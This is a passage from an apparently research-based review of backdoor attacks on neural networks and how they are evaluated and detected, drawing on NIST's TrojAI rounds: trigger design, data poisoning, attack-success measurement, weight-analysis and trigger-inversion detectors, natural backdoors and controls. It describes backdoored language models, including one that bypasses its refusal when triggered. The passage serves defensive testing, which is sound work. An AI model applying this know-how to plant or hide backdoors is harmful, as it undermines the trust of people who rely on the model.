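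Bajcsy and Bros do not report how many of the 13 flipped labels the vote restored or how many correct labels it changed, so their example illustrates the method without measuring how well it works.

### One label repaired and one spoiled

A smaller example shows both effects. Take bins 0.5 units wide and look at three of them:

| Bin | Distance | Blue pairs | Orange pairs | Mixed pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
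| 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 40 | 30 | 5 | 240 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 30 | 25 | 40 | 18.75 |
| 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 10 | 15 | 60 | 2.5 |

For bin 0, the ratio is 40 × 30 ÷ 5 = 240, by far the largest. The radius is therefore 0.5 × (0.5 + 0) = 0.25.

Suppose dots to the right of the line x = 0 are blue and dots to the left are orange. A test point at (2, 1) is blue, but the backdoor has flipped its label to orange. Three training points lie within 0.25 of it, at (2.1, 1.1), (1.9, 1.2) and (2, 0.8). All three are blue, so the vote changes the label back to blue.

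Another test point, at (0.05, 1), is also blue, and the network has classified it correctly. One blue training point lies nearby, at (0.15, 1.1), along with two orange ones just across the line, at (−0.05, 1.1) and (−0.1, 0.9). The vote is two to one for orange, so the point is wrongly relabelled orange.

Bajcsy and Bros say that the opposite colour must "dominate" but don't give a threshold. If the rule required three quarters of the neighbours to have the opposite colour, the second point would keep its correct label, but some flipped points near the boundary would keep their wrong ones. A backdoor usually affects few inputs, so even a few new errors can outweigh the corrections. If the vote restored all 13 flipped labels but made 14 correct ones wrong, overall accuracy would be lower than without the defence. That might still be worthwhile if the attacker's errors were more dangerous.

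### Where the vote fails

Proximity analysis needs training points with correct labels. The checksum backdoor leaves the labels intact because the attacker changes only the code, but poisoned data can make the defence fail. The larger orange circle in the disc pattern has a radius of 1.5. With R = 0.707, a dot less than 0.79 units from the centre of that circle has only poisoned training points around it. The network classifies the dot as orange, the neighbouring points are also labelled orange, and the backdoor survives. A defence that did well against the checksum could therefore fail completely against a patch planted in the same simulator. Bajcsy and Bros note that some of the simulator's poisoned patterns violate the assumption behind their defence.

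Proximity analysis assumes that a smooth boundary separates the classes well, so that labels do not change abruptly over short distances. Spirals, interleaved grids and noisy patterns with overlapping colours violate this assumption. On a spiral, a circular neighbourhood can include dots from the next arm. A suitable neighbourhood would have to follow the curve, but the user cannot know the right shape in advance. Bajcsy and Bros present the defence as following earlier research on training networks to resist small input changes. That research offers guarantees for small changes, but those guarantees do not apply to proximity analysis because it does not train the network.

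Where the training points are correct and plentiful, a different objection is that the vote could label the dots without a network. People use neural networks for pictures and speech largely because comparing an input with its nearest examples works less well. Whenever the two methods disagree, proximity analysis uses the weaker one's label. It makes most sense where the vote is nearly unanimous, and a cautious user could investigate disagreements instead of changing the label automatically.

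The vote also produces no result when a test point has no neighbours within R. The stated rule then keeps the network's label, even if the backdoor has flipped it. An attacker who knows where the training points are sparse could choose triggered inputs in those regions.

The formula for the radius multiplies two counts but divides by only one, so it favours bins that contain many pairs. Suppose one bin has 10 blue pairs, 10 orange pairs and 1 mixed pair, which gives a ratio of 100. Another has 100 blue, 100 orange and 90 mixed pairs, which gives a ratio of about 111. The formula selects the second bin, although 31% of its pairs are mixed, compared with 5% in the first. The formula also divides by zero when a bin has no mixed pairs, and such bins are to be expected when the colours are far apart.

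Pictures raise a further difficulty, because distances become more alike when each input consists of many numbers. For points placed at random in a square, the standard deviation of the distance between two points is about 48% of the average distance. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and for random points in that many dimensions the standard deviation is only about 1% of the average. Nearly all pairs would then fall into one or two bins, and a slightly larger radius could change a point's neighbours from almost none of the other points to almost all of them.

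Distances vary more between real pictures than between random points. But two photographs of different signs against the same sky can be closer, pixel by pixel, than two photographs of the same sign in different light. A defender could instead measure distances between the network's internal signals, which often group pictures by what they show. The defence would then depend on the backdoored network itself, and the trigger might move an input's internal signals close to those of training points from the wrong class.

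### Uses of a toy network

In the version published in the AAAI Symposium Series, Bajcsy and Bros (2025) describe the simulator as a teaching tool and as a setting for a game between people who plant backdoors and people who defend against them. One player might plant the checksum, and the other might defend with the vote. The first could then switch to a spiral, or poison the training dots as well, and the second would need another defence. Each round takes seconds, and both players can see which dots changed colour.

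Players can also use the game to find simpler defences. In Bajcsy and Bros's example, the attacker changed only the eighth and later decimal places of the dot's horizontal position. If the program rounded every coordinate to four places, the original dot and the altered one would become the same input and get the same label. This defence would need no training data or vote. Bajcsy and Bros similarly mention that hardware with lower numerical precision leaves an attacker fewer digits to work with. An attacker who expected the rounding would have to move the dot further, and the players could measure how much further.

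For research, the simulator is best at showing that an idea is wrong or incomplete. If the vote fails on a two-dimensional spiral of a few hundred dots, the method is probably at fault, because the user can inspect every distance and label. The same is true of the detector based on internal states, because the user can take an afternoon to compare the differences in those states with the noise from retraining.

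Success on dots is much weaker evidence. The simulated networks have at most ten input features, two classes and only fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives signals from all the neurons in the previous layer. Bajcsy and colleagues point out that networks used in practice can have thousands of features, hundreds of layers and up to thousands of classes, and that the number of possible pairs of original and target class grows with the number of classes. Most image classifiers also contain other kinds of layer, in which a backdoor might leave different traces. A good result with the vote also doesn't show that a defender has found the trigger, because the vote depends on how close an input is to training points, not on how close a recovered trigger is to the planted one.

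## Planting the backdoor and checking that it works

In NIST's simulator, a tester can plant a backdoor in seconds and watch which dots change colour. With a full-sized network, the tester has to decide what the backdoor should do, choose a trigger, poison part of the data, train the model, and check that the backdoor works well enough to include the model in the testbed. Several of these choices can make the backdoor easier or harder to find.

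### Deciding what the backdoor should do

The tester has to define the backdoor's intended behaviour precisely enough to count how often it occurs. For an image classifier, this means naming a target class and one or more source classes. The trigger should make the classifier label pictures from the source classes as the target class. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's testers put up to four triggers in one classifier, each with its own source and target. The testers stopped at four because more triggers could have caused more accidental misclassifications.

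Backdoors can do different harm in other kinds of model. Object detectors draw boxes around the things they recognise in a picture, and TrojAI's triggers could delete a box, add a false one, move one or change its label. In one example, a patch on a zebra made the model miss that zebra while it still found the others. The testers planted backdoors in agents trained by reinforcement learning by changing the reward. One agent had to cross a grid without stepping into lava, but training rewarded it for stepping into the lava when the trigger was present.

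The definition also determines how the tester measures success. Some of TrojAI's backdoored language models answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a fictional product. The models wrote adverts that were not in their training data, so counting only exact copies of the training adverts would have underestimated the attack success rate.

### Choosing the trigger

TrojAI's first round, which NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* documents, used single-coloured polygons on invented traffic signs. The second, described in NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, added colour filters like those in photo apps. TrojAI (2020), in *Round4 Is Now Live*, then announced models with several triggers and triggers that worked only under certain conditions. The table gives the main types, with text counterparts that illustrate the idea and are not all triggers TrojAI used:

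| Trigger | What sets it off in a picture | Counterpart in text | Assumption it defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | A polygon on any sign | A phrase in any review | None that Neural Cleanse relies on |
| Class-conditional | A polygon on a stop sign only | A phrase in a positive review only | One change works on every class |
| Spatial | A polygon at the bottom left of the sign | A phrase in the first sentence | The position doesn't matter |
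| Spectral | A polygon, but only if it is red | A word, but only in capitals | The right shape is enough |
| Whole-image filter | A sepia tone over the picture | A style of writing | The trigger is small and in one place |

Neural Cleanse looks for a change that works on every source class. A class-conditional trigger works on only one, so such a change may not exist. The defender can search each pair of source and target classes separately, but this takes much longer. A network with 25 classes, the most in TrojAI's second round, needs 25 × 24 = 600 searches, compared with 25 for a global trigger.

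A search can come close to a spatial or spectral trigger and still miss it. A candidate patch with the right shape and colour may have no effect because the detector tries it in the wrong place. Similarly, a detector that tests shapes in a few standard colours can miss a trigger that works only in one shade of red.

A filter changes every pixel, so a search for an unusually small change may miss it. Triggers that cover the whole picture are also common outside TrojAI. Wu and colleagues classify 13 of BackdoorBench's 20 attacks as this kind. Six attacks make a different trigger for each picture, which defeats a search for a single pattern that works on every picture.

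TrojAI's text triggers were single words and short phrases. It did not try triggers that affect the whole text. Odd combinations of words were more specific but easier to notice. Common phrases were less conspicuous, but users could type them by chance and set off the backdoor.

A trigger should also be one an attacker could produce. In the first version of the lava game, the trigger changed the numbers that reached the agent, so a real attacker would have had to tamper with the signal between the sensor and the network. A later version used a cross of five lava squares, which could occur in the game anyway. When the testers planted backdoors in PDF malware detectors, they changed numerical features of each file and kept only the versions that corresponded to a valid PDF.

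### Poisoning the data, including the wrong classes

Suppose a tester has 50,000 training pictures in ten equal classes. The tester adds the trigger to 500 pictures from the nine classes other than the target and gives them the target label. The poisoning rate is 500 ÷ 50,000, or 1%. But 5,500 pictures now have the target label, and 9% of those are poisoned. NIST uses this share of the target class for TrojAI's image rounds, so its figures look much higher than those in papers that divide by the whole training set.

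In the first round, NIST poisoned either about 10% or about 50% of the pictures in the target class, with triggers covering about 6% or 20% of the sign. Neither the share of poisoned pictures nor the size of the trigger was clearly related to the detectors' errors, at least when every network was over 99% accurate.

The labels need as much care as the quantity. A tester who wants a class-conditional backdoor might put a red polygon only on stop signs and label those pictures "speed limit". Every picture with a red polygon then has the same label, so a network can fit the data by learning that a red polygon means "speed limit", and the trigger may work on all signs.

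TrojAI's testers prevented this by also putting triggers on signs from other classes and leaving their labels correct. For example, a give-way sign with a red polygon was still labelled a give-way sign. The polygon alone no longer predicted the label, so the network had to learn the combination of polygon and stop sign. Testers can also train a network to respond only to polygons in a particular place (a spatial trigger) or colour (a spectral trigger) by adding correctly labelled signs with polygons in the wrong place or colour.

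The tester should check that a class-conditional backdoor is limited to its source class by putting the trigger on test images from the other classes. If the trigger changes the model's prediction for 97% of stop signs but also for 60% of give-way signs, the backdoor is much closer to a global one than the tester intended. Detecting it is then an easier test than detecting a truly class-conditional backdoor.

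The extra pictures also make data filters harder to score. With 500 relabelled pictures and 500 correctly labelled ones that carry the trigger, the tester has altered 2% of the training set but mislabelled only 1%. The tester has to decide in advance whether removing these correctly labelled pictures counts as an error.

In some attacks, every label stays correct. For the PDF malware detectors, the testers put the trigger into harmless files and left them labelled as harmless. The network learned to associate the trigger with harmless files, so an attacker could add the trigger to malware to get it past the detector.

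### Training from scratch or fine-tuning

Poisoning the data does not guarantee a working backdoor. Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, planted backdoors in many classifiers of handwritten digits. Whether the backdoor worked depended on the type of trigger, the poisoning rate and the batch size (the number of examples the network processes before each weight update). Neural Cleanse found anomalies in about 18% of their models. To interpret a figure like this, a reader needs to know how well the backdoors worked.

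The tester also has to choose between training each model from scratch and fine-tuning copies of one base model. Training from scratch begins with random weights, so even two clean models end up with very different weights. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, it might be 0.51 in a clean copy and 0.56 in a backdoored one. A defender who has the base model can subtract it and notice the larger change. In two models trained from scratch, the same weight might be −0.30 in one and 0.42 in the other even if both are clean.

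Reese and colleagues say that planting backdoors in pre-trained models made detection easier in some ways, especially for weight analysis. They found that trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch. So the training method can change which kind of detector looks better.

TrojAI's testers trained models from scratch whenever they could, partly to make detection harder. They fine-tuned all the large language models because training these from scratch would have taken too much computing power. The effects of size and planting method are therefore hard to separate in TrojAI's results. Weight analysis worked best on small models. If fine-tuning made the large ones easier to analyse, the effect of size alone may be even greater than the results suggest.

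One attacker that TrojAI considered downloads a public model, adds a backdoor and uploads it again under a similar name. Planting the backdoor by fine-tuning is realistic for this attacker. A defender may recognise the original model and be able to compare it with the backdoored one. Testers should specify whether the defender has the base model, since withholding it could remove the main advantage of weight analysis.

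Editing the weights directly, as Hong and colleagues did with image classifiers, also works on language models. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, which needs only 15 clean examples and their poisoned versions. It often reached attack success rates near 100% on models with up to 6 billion parameters. Later work used the same general approach to make a whole topic, such as computer science, the trigger. Such a backdoor would be hard to find by searching for a suspicious word or phrase, because many different texts would set it off.

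### Testing the backdoor against a clean model

The tester now has to find out whether the backdoor works. In the example with 50,000 training pictures, suppose there are also 10,000 test pictures, 1,000 of them from the target class. Those 1,000 don't count towards the attack success rate, a rule that *BITE* (2022), a paper on backdoors in text classifiers, also applies. The tester adds the trigger to the other 9,000 pictures and gives them to both the backdoored model and its clean counterpart:

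| Model | Triggered pictures assigned to the target class | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 8,730 of 9,000 | 97% |
| Clean counterpart | 90 of 9,000 | 1% |

The backdoor has raised the rate by 96 percentage points. If the clean counterpart had assigned 8,100 pictures to the target class, its rate would have been 90%, and the backdoor would have added only seven points. Readers of a paper that reported only the backdoored model's 97% could not tell these two cases apart.

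This happens with real triggers. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, trained clean and backdoored text classifiers and gave both the same triggered texts. These are some of their results for BERT, a language model from Google that they fine-tuned to classify texts:

| Trigger | Task | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference |
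|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | Film reviews | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 points |
| Sentence structure | Film reviews | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 points |
| Poetic style | Film reviews | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 points |
| Poetic style | Hate speech | 88.55% | 90.04% | 1.49 points |

The poetic style misled the clean models because rewriting a text changes much more than adding a word. Shen and colleagues classed 21.1% of the film reviews in this style as unlike the training data, which makes errors likely with or without a backdoor. In other cases, the rewriting had changed the meaning of the review, so the target label was correct. *BITE* checks for this by measuring label consistency, which is whether the original label still fits a poisoned text. A whole-image filter needs a similar check, since a dark filter could make some signs unreadable.

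Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference between the two rates:

attack success rate difference = |rate for backdoored model − rate for clean model|

The difference is a better measure of what the backdoor adds, but it can make a backdoor look weak when the clean rate is already high. With poetic film reviews, the clean model assigned all but 20.55% of the texts to the target class. The gain of 13.90 points is about two thirds of that remainder, so this backdoor had a substantial effect. For hate speech, the gain was only 13% of the remainder. Taking the absolute value also hides failures, because a backdoor that lowered the rate by ten points would get the same score as one that raised it by ten. Publishing both rates is safer.

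A single clean counterpart gives only one estimate of the clean rate. Ordinary training can also produce trigger-like weaknesses that vary from model to model, so the tester should use several clean models if training them takes little compute.

Checking the finished model can also catch mistakes in the planting code. In TrojAI's first round, a software bug left four of the 1,000 training models and two of the 100 test models without any trigger, although they were labelled as poisoned. If half of the test models had that label, a detector that classified every model correctly would have had a measured true positive rate of 48 out of 50, or 96%. Measuring attack success on each model would probably have exposed the error before the release.

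### Which models to keep

Testers usually set minimums for clean accuracy and attack success and discard models that fall short. These minimums differ widely. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), which varied how intensively the attacker trained the model, required an attack success rate of at least 70%. TrojAI's April 2024 round on language models required more than 95% for every trigger in a model.

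Some of the 28,235 models that TrojAI left out of its rounds missed the criterion for attack success, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. Others were surplus or too inaccurate. More than half of the left-out models, 15,464, came from one round on text sentiment, and 5,469 came from a round on Android malware. NIST published metadata with the models and advises users to examine it before deciding whether a model is fit for use.

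Testers must be somewhat selective about the models they use, because a model whose backdoor failed shouldn't count as backdoored, and a clean classifier that makes many ordinary mistakes can look backdoored. TrojAI's testers tried to reduce such mistakes and make the networks harder to mislead. They aimed for high accuracy and, according to NIST's *image classification dec2020*, added adversarial training in the third round.

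But a high minimum attack success rate also excludes backdoors that work only some of the time. For example, a tester might plant 200 backdoors, of which 120 meet the minimum. If a detector finds 90% of those 120 and 40% of the other 80, its true positive rate is 90% in the published test but 70% across all 200 models.

Weak backdoors can still be useful to an attacker. Reese and colleagues point out that a model may receive the trigger many times or have many users. If a trigger works 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Weak backdoors may also need fewer poisoned examples, which would make the attack harder to notice.

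### How well detectors find weak backdoors

Reese and colleagues tested TrojAI's detectors on models that NIST had trained but left out of the official rounds. The first experiment used models that find the answer to a question in a passage. To enter the official round in August 2023, a backdoored model needed an F1 score above 0.75 both on ordinary questions and for giving the attacker's answer when the trigger was present. F1 measures how closely the model's answer matches the expected one, from 0 to 1.

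For the weak set, they kept the minimum for ordinary questions but chose models with trigger scores below 0.75. Most of these scores were between about 0.1 and 0.4, and none was above 0.6. They then ran every detector that teams had submitted by March 2024 and measured how well each told the weak models from the clean models in the original test.

Most detectors did slightly worse, but the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. A detector's score on strong backdoors did not reliably predict how much its performance fell. In this round, at least, selecting strong backdoors seems to have raised the detectors' scores only a little. However, slightly more of the weak models did poorly on ordinary questions, so some detectors may have picked up signs of poor training as well as signs of the backdoor.

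The second experiment, which gave a different result, used large language models from the April 2024 round. Models in that round had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and meet the 95% minimum for attack success. Reese and colleagues found 12 models out of 40 that passed the MMLU test but had an attack success rate below 95% for every trigger. They then ran each team's best detector on these 12.

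Four of these detectors had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on TrojAI's official test set, which has strong backdoors. On the weak models, whose backdoors are less reliable, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing.

This experiment is small, though, and the four detectors stood out because of perfect scores on only 12 official test models. If half of those models were backdoored, a detector that ranked them at random would have had a 1 in 924 chance of a perfect score, so luck alone is unlikely to explain all four. But a moderately good detector could have been lucky and would then tend to do worse on new models. The two experiments also defined weakness differently. A language model with an attack success rate of 90% counted as weak, while all the weak question-answering models had trigger scores of 0.6 or less.

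Another experiment by Reese and colleagues suggests that attack success may not be the main reason some backdoors are easier to find. They examined 40 of the 209 models trained for the April 2024 round, including some that NIST had not released. For each backdoor, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use the model's internal signals to predict whether an input has activated the backdoor. Some of the inputs without the trigger contained its last word, so that the probes could not rely on that word alone.

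The probes worked better on backdoors with higher attack success rates (a correlation of about 0.8), but how the testers had planted the backdoor mattered more. The best probe for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the attacker's chosen response came immediately after the trigger in the training examples, and 0.865 when the response could appear anywhere after the trigger.

When Reese and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the correlation with attack success fell to 0.48 in the first and −0.20 in the second. Much of the apparent advantage of strong backdoors therefore came from where the response appeared in the training data. A tester comparing detection of strong and weak backdoors should use the same placement for both.

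The exact wording of the trigger also left traces in these models. After training on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", a model given only "mercury" would supply the other two words. A defender could look for such backdoors by prompting the model with single words and checking for unusually confident completions. TrojAI's testers considered these backdoors too easy to detect, and they trained later models to change the meaning of the response, for example by adding the advert, instead of giving a fixed reply.

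## Clean comparison models and false clues

A detector can get a perfect score on a testbed without learning anything about backdoors. Suppose a tester trains 100 clean models for ten passes through the data and 100 backdoored models for twelve, to make sure they learn the backdoor. Weights usually keep changing during training, so a detector could separate the two groups just by measuring how much the weights have changed. It would then miss a backdoored model trained for ten passes and flag a clean one trained for twelve. Clean models guard against this only if the backdoor is the only difference between them and the backdoored models.

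The risk is greatest for weight analysis, because its detectors usually learn from examples what a backdoored model looks like.

### How weight analysis works

The developer of such a detector fits a classifier to features of the parameters of reference models known to be clean or backdoored. The classifier can then score new models. The features can be as simple as the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer. Reese and colleagues report that one TrojAI team used such statistics with standard classifiers and reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in two of the three rounds on malware detectors, but only 0.72 in the other.

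Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, used the weights themselves as features. Their main method handles one network design at a time and treats each tensor (a block of weights, such as those of one layer) separately at first:

1. Subtract the weights of the pre-trained model from which all the reference models started. This leaves only what fine-tuning changed.
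2. Divide each tensor by its standard deviation, so that differences in overall size matter less.
3. Train a small classifier on each tensor and keep the 25 tensors whose classifiers do best on models left out of the training.
4. Try every remaining weight as a detector on its own, and keep the 1,000 weights whose ROC-AUC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction.
5. Fit one classifier, a logistic regression, to these 1,000 weights.

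The last step gives the probability that a model has a backdoor:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a₁x₁ + … + a₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b))

Here the x values are the model's 1,000 selected weights, and the a values and b are fitted numbers. The probability is 50% if the sum in the brackets is 0, and 88% if it is 2.

Huster and colleagues ran this one method on six TrojAI rounds, while most rival teams adapted their methods to each round. These are the ROC-AUCs on TrojAI's test models:

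| Round | Linear classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In round 13, the test models differed from the training models and had different triggers. The linear classifier did little better than guessing, and the only method to exceed 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion.

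Networks trained from scratch are harder to compare because the neurons in a layer can come in any order without changing what the network computes, so the 500th weight in one network need not correspond to the 500th in another. Huster and colleagues therefore sorted the values in each tensor from smallest to largest. In a 2022 competition with models trained from scratch, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign classifiers. Sorting worsened detection on fine-tuned models, presumably because the positions of their weights carry information. For one design in round 11, the ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

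The method generally needed about 50 reference models of the same design.

### Learning the habits of the factory

The developer of a classifier may not know what it has learned. Huster and colleagues also looked at norms, which measure the overall size of the weights in a tensor. In round 11, the norms of clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that a threshold did no better than chance, although one might expect backdoored models to have larger norms because a small trigger has to have a large effect. But a classifier given each tensor's norm separately classified 64% of held-out models correctly. Huster and colleagues have no strong explanation for this. The classifier may have detected traces of the backdoors, or some difference in how TrojAI produced the clean and backdoored models.

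In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for trigger words in small fine-tuned language models. The method subtracts the base model's weights, measures how strongly the remaining change acts on each token (a word or part of a word), and compares the result with the same measurement on clean fine-tunes. It flags a model as backdoored if the model's highest score exceeds that of every held-out clean model.

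Khilar then trained some clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Two of them scored 5% and 6% above the threshold, so the detector flagged two of the six clean models in that test. All the clean models in the earlier tests came from one training recipe, so the false positive rate held only for that recipe. Khilar removed both false alarms by rescaling each model's changes to the median size for clean models, and the detector still flagged every backdoored model in the run.

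Testing on a new trigger does not rule out this kind of mistake. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks on pictures of clothing, with two kinds of trigger. They fitted their classifier to models with one trigger and tested it on models with the other. With sorted weights, the ROC-AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00, so the classifier had not just memorised one trigger. But the same team had made all 400 networks. If its training habits had left the same false clue in both groups of backdoored models, the classifier could have used that clue on the new trigger too.

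### Detectors outside their own round

Reese and colleagues tested how specialised TrojAI's detectors were to the models they were built for. They ran the detectors submitted to three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from all three. They scored the detectors by cross-entropy loss, which is low when a detector gives the right answers high probabilities and rises steeply for confident mistakes.

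Most of the good detectors did much worse on other rounds. The ARM-UCSD team's December 2020 detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on the other two sets. The Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team improved over time. None of its December 2020 detectors did well on the February 2021 models, but some of its February 2021 detectors also did well on the August 2020 models and fairly well on the December 2020 models.

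These failures have at least two possible causes. The later rounds brought new kinds of trigger, and the December 2020 round also introduced adversarial training. A detector could therefore fail because the triggers were new or because the models were trained differently. To tell which, a tester would have to change either the triggers or the training procedure while keeping the other fixed.

Reese and colleagues also checked whether detectors had memorised the models they were trained on. They ran the February 2021 detectors on the models that teams had trained on, the official test models and a further held-out set. Three early submissions from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did very well on the training models and poorly on the other two sets. The team's next submission did worse on the training models and better on the other two. In the examples they examined, no team did much better on the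 test models than on the held-out ones, so the teams had probably not learned the test set through repeated submissions. However, all three sets were generated by the same process, and regularities left by that process would have helped a detector equally on each.

### Three things that resemble a backdoor

Even a detector that has learned nothing about the factory can flag a clean model, because clean models have weaknesses of their own.

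The simplest false clue is ordinary misclassification. If two speed-limit signs differ in one digit, a clean classifier may often confuse them, and a small change to that digit will turn one label into the other. A trigger-inversion detector may report this change as a trigger. Liu (2021) says in *EX-RAY* that existing scanners can produce hundreds of false alarms on clean models. *EX-RAY* finds the smallest set of features that separates the two classes and compares it with the features of the suspected trigger. If they differ, it treats the trigger as planted. This removed between 78% and 100% of the false alarms from ABS, a neuron-scanning detector, but increased the number of missed backdoors by up to 30%. An attacker who knew the rule could choose a trigger that looks like part of the target class.

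Adversarial examples are inputs that someone alters after training to fool a clean model. Many of these alterations work on only one picture, unlike a trigger. But an attacker can adjust a patch until it fools the model on many pictures, without changing the training data or the weights. Trigger inversion runs a similar search and can find such patches for a clean model.

Natural backdoors come from ordinary training. If most of the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) hypothesizes that such backdoors are widespread, and compares them to software vulnerabilities, which an attacker can also exploit with a fixed change to the input. Natural backdoors are hard to separate clearly from adversarial examples. A patch that fools a clean model on most pictures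 is made after training, but it works because training left a weakness.

### Clean models that many detectors misjudged

Reese and colleagues first looked for natural backdoors in the clean models that detectors most often misjudged. For each of TrojAI's first 12 rounds, they took every team's best detector and selected the clean models that at least half of these detectors had wrongly flagged as backdoored. Over all 12 rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean models (about 7%) met this criterion. The share in a single round ranged from 1% to 14%.

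They then compared the settings of the misjudged models with those of 10,000 random groups of the same size. In the February 2021 round, only the strength of adversarial training stood out, and it tended to be higher in the misjudged models. Such training may have made some clean models harder to recognise as clean. In the March 2021 round on text sentiment, half of the 36 misjudged models had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets used in the round.

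Neither pattern proves that the models contain natural backdoors. The detectors may have worked poorly on models trained on grocery reviews, and they correctly classified many clean models with the same settings. Researchers who test 20 settings at the 95% confidence level should also expect about one to appear significant by chance.

### Searching traffic-sign classifiers for natural triggers

Reese and colleagues next searched for natural triggers directly. They took the round 11 test models, which classify traffic signs, and optimised patches to make each model mislabel signs in a consistent way. They tried three patch sizes and two positions, on the sign and in the background, with five attempts per model for each combination. The small patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, much like TrojAI's planted polygons.

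Large patches in the background fooled clean and backdoored models alike, because the patch in effect became the main sign in the picture. Small patches on the sign were less reliable, except in some backdoored models, where they succeeded more than 80% of the time. In many of these cases the search had found the planted backdoor. When the class under attack had a planted trigger, 73% of these successful patches produced the same wrong label as that trigger, and most of the recovered patches looked like the original trigger.

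Reese and colleagues then set aside the patches that shared a source or target label with a planted trigger. The remaining patches had similar success rates in clean and backdoored models. The researchers appear to conclude that none of the remaining small patches on the sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, although their sentence seems to be missing a "not". TrojAI's planted triggers worked almost every time. The pattern on the patch also mattered, since small patches of random noise on the sign almost always had success rates below 10%.

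In these models, natural weaknesses existed but were less reliable than planted backdoors. Reese and colleagues judge that these weaknesses did not distort TrojAI's scores, but Round 11 was a poor test of that. Only one of its 108 clean models was wrongly flagged as backdoored by at least half of the teams, so there were hardly any widespread false alarms that natural triggers could explain.

In a further experiment, Reese and colleagues looked for circumstances that changed a model's error rate without changing the correct label. They fine-tuned a classifier to recognise about 60 kinds of place, such as airports and hospitals, in satellite pictures. For military sites, the error rate for pictures taken between 8 and 9 o'clock differed from the rest by about 14 standard errors. For one band of longitudes, it differed by more than 15.

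They tried many time windows and bands and kept the largest differences. This inflates such figures, but chance could hardly produce differences this large. But the two results may have a common cause. Many imaging satellites pass over each place at roughly the same local time, so if the hours are in Universal Time, the longitude can largely be inferred from the hour. The analysis assumes the two are independent.

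An attacker can't move a military base to another longitude. Reese and colleagues give a more practical example, in which the owner of a base builds a football pitch on it because the classifier associates pitches with schools. They did not test this example, and they left for later work whether models with more such weaknesses also cause more false alarms.

### Language models

In language models, Reese and colleagues studied only planted triggers, as a first step towards studying natural ones. They measured attention, the numbers that determine how much a model uses each earlier token when it processes the next one.

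A backdoored version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters was tested on one request for help with robbing a bank. The model refused the request without the trigger but agreed when the trigger was added, and the trigger word received a large share of the attention. The attention result is weak evidence, because the researchers added together the attention on the trigger's seven tokens, and ordinary words such as "rob" also received a lot.

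The second part of the study had better controls. It compared a clean 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with two backdoored versions, one triggered by the word "thick" and the other by "seriously". On five prompts per trigger, each trigger word received more attention in the model trained to respond to it than in the other two. Attention can therefore reflect a planted trigger. The study contained no natural triggers, so it is still unknown whether one would look different.

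### When an alarm on a natural backdoor is an error

Suppose a detector flags 12 of 100 clean models, and in nine of the 12 the tester finds a small patch that fools the model on more than 80% of pictures. If the detector is meant to find tampering, all 12 alarms are wrong and the false positive rate is 12%. But nine of the alarms are right if it is meant to find models that are unsafe to use. The tester must then search the other 88 models for the same weakness. If none of them has it, the detector has wrongly flagged 3 of the 91 models without the weakness, a false positive rate of about 3%. If some do, the detector has missed them.

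A company needs the first figure if it wants to accuse a supplier of sabotage, but the second matters more when it is deciding whether to install a classifier in a delivery robot, because a thief with the right sticker can exploit either kind of backdoor. Testers can report both figures if they decide before the test how reliable a natural trigger must be to count.

*Lie Detector* (2025) proposes a way to separate planted backdoors from clean models that behave oddly. The defender fine-tunes the model on a tenth of the clean data and counts it as backdoored if the attack success rate drops by more than 20%. This works only if fine-tuning weakens planted backdoors and leaves natural ones mostly intact, and neither is certain. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that some planted backdoors in language models survive further safety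 training. Extra training on clean data could also correct a natural shortcut.

### Controls that expose false clues

A tester can check for false clues with extra clean models or with deliberately uninformative detectors:

| Control | What the tester does | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Gives each backdoored model a clean twin with the same starting weights, data and training length | The detector does clearly worse on the pairs than on unmatched models |
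| Trigger without backdoor | Trains clean models on data that contain the trigger with correct labels | The detector flags these models too |
| Harmless fine-tuning | Fine-tunes clean models on harmless data with various settings | Their scores approach those of backdoored models |
| Metadata only | Gives a classifier only file size, accuracy and training length | The classifier separates the groups better than chance |
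| Shuffled labels | Reassigns the labels "clean" and "backdoored" at random and repeats the whole procedure | The average ROC-AUC on held-out models stays above 0.5 |

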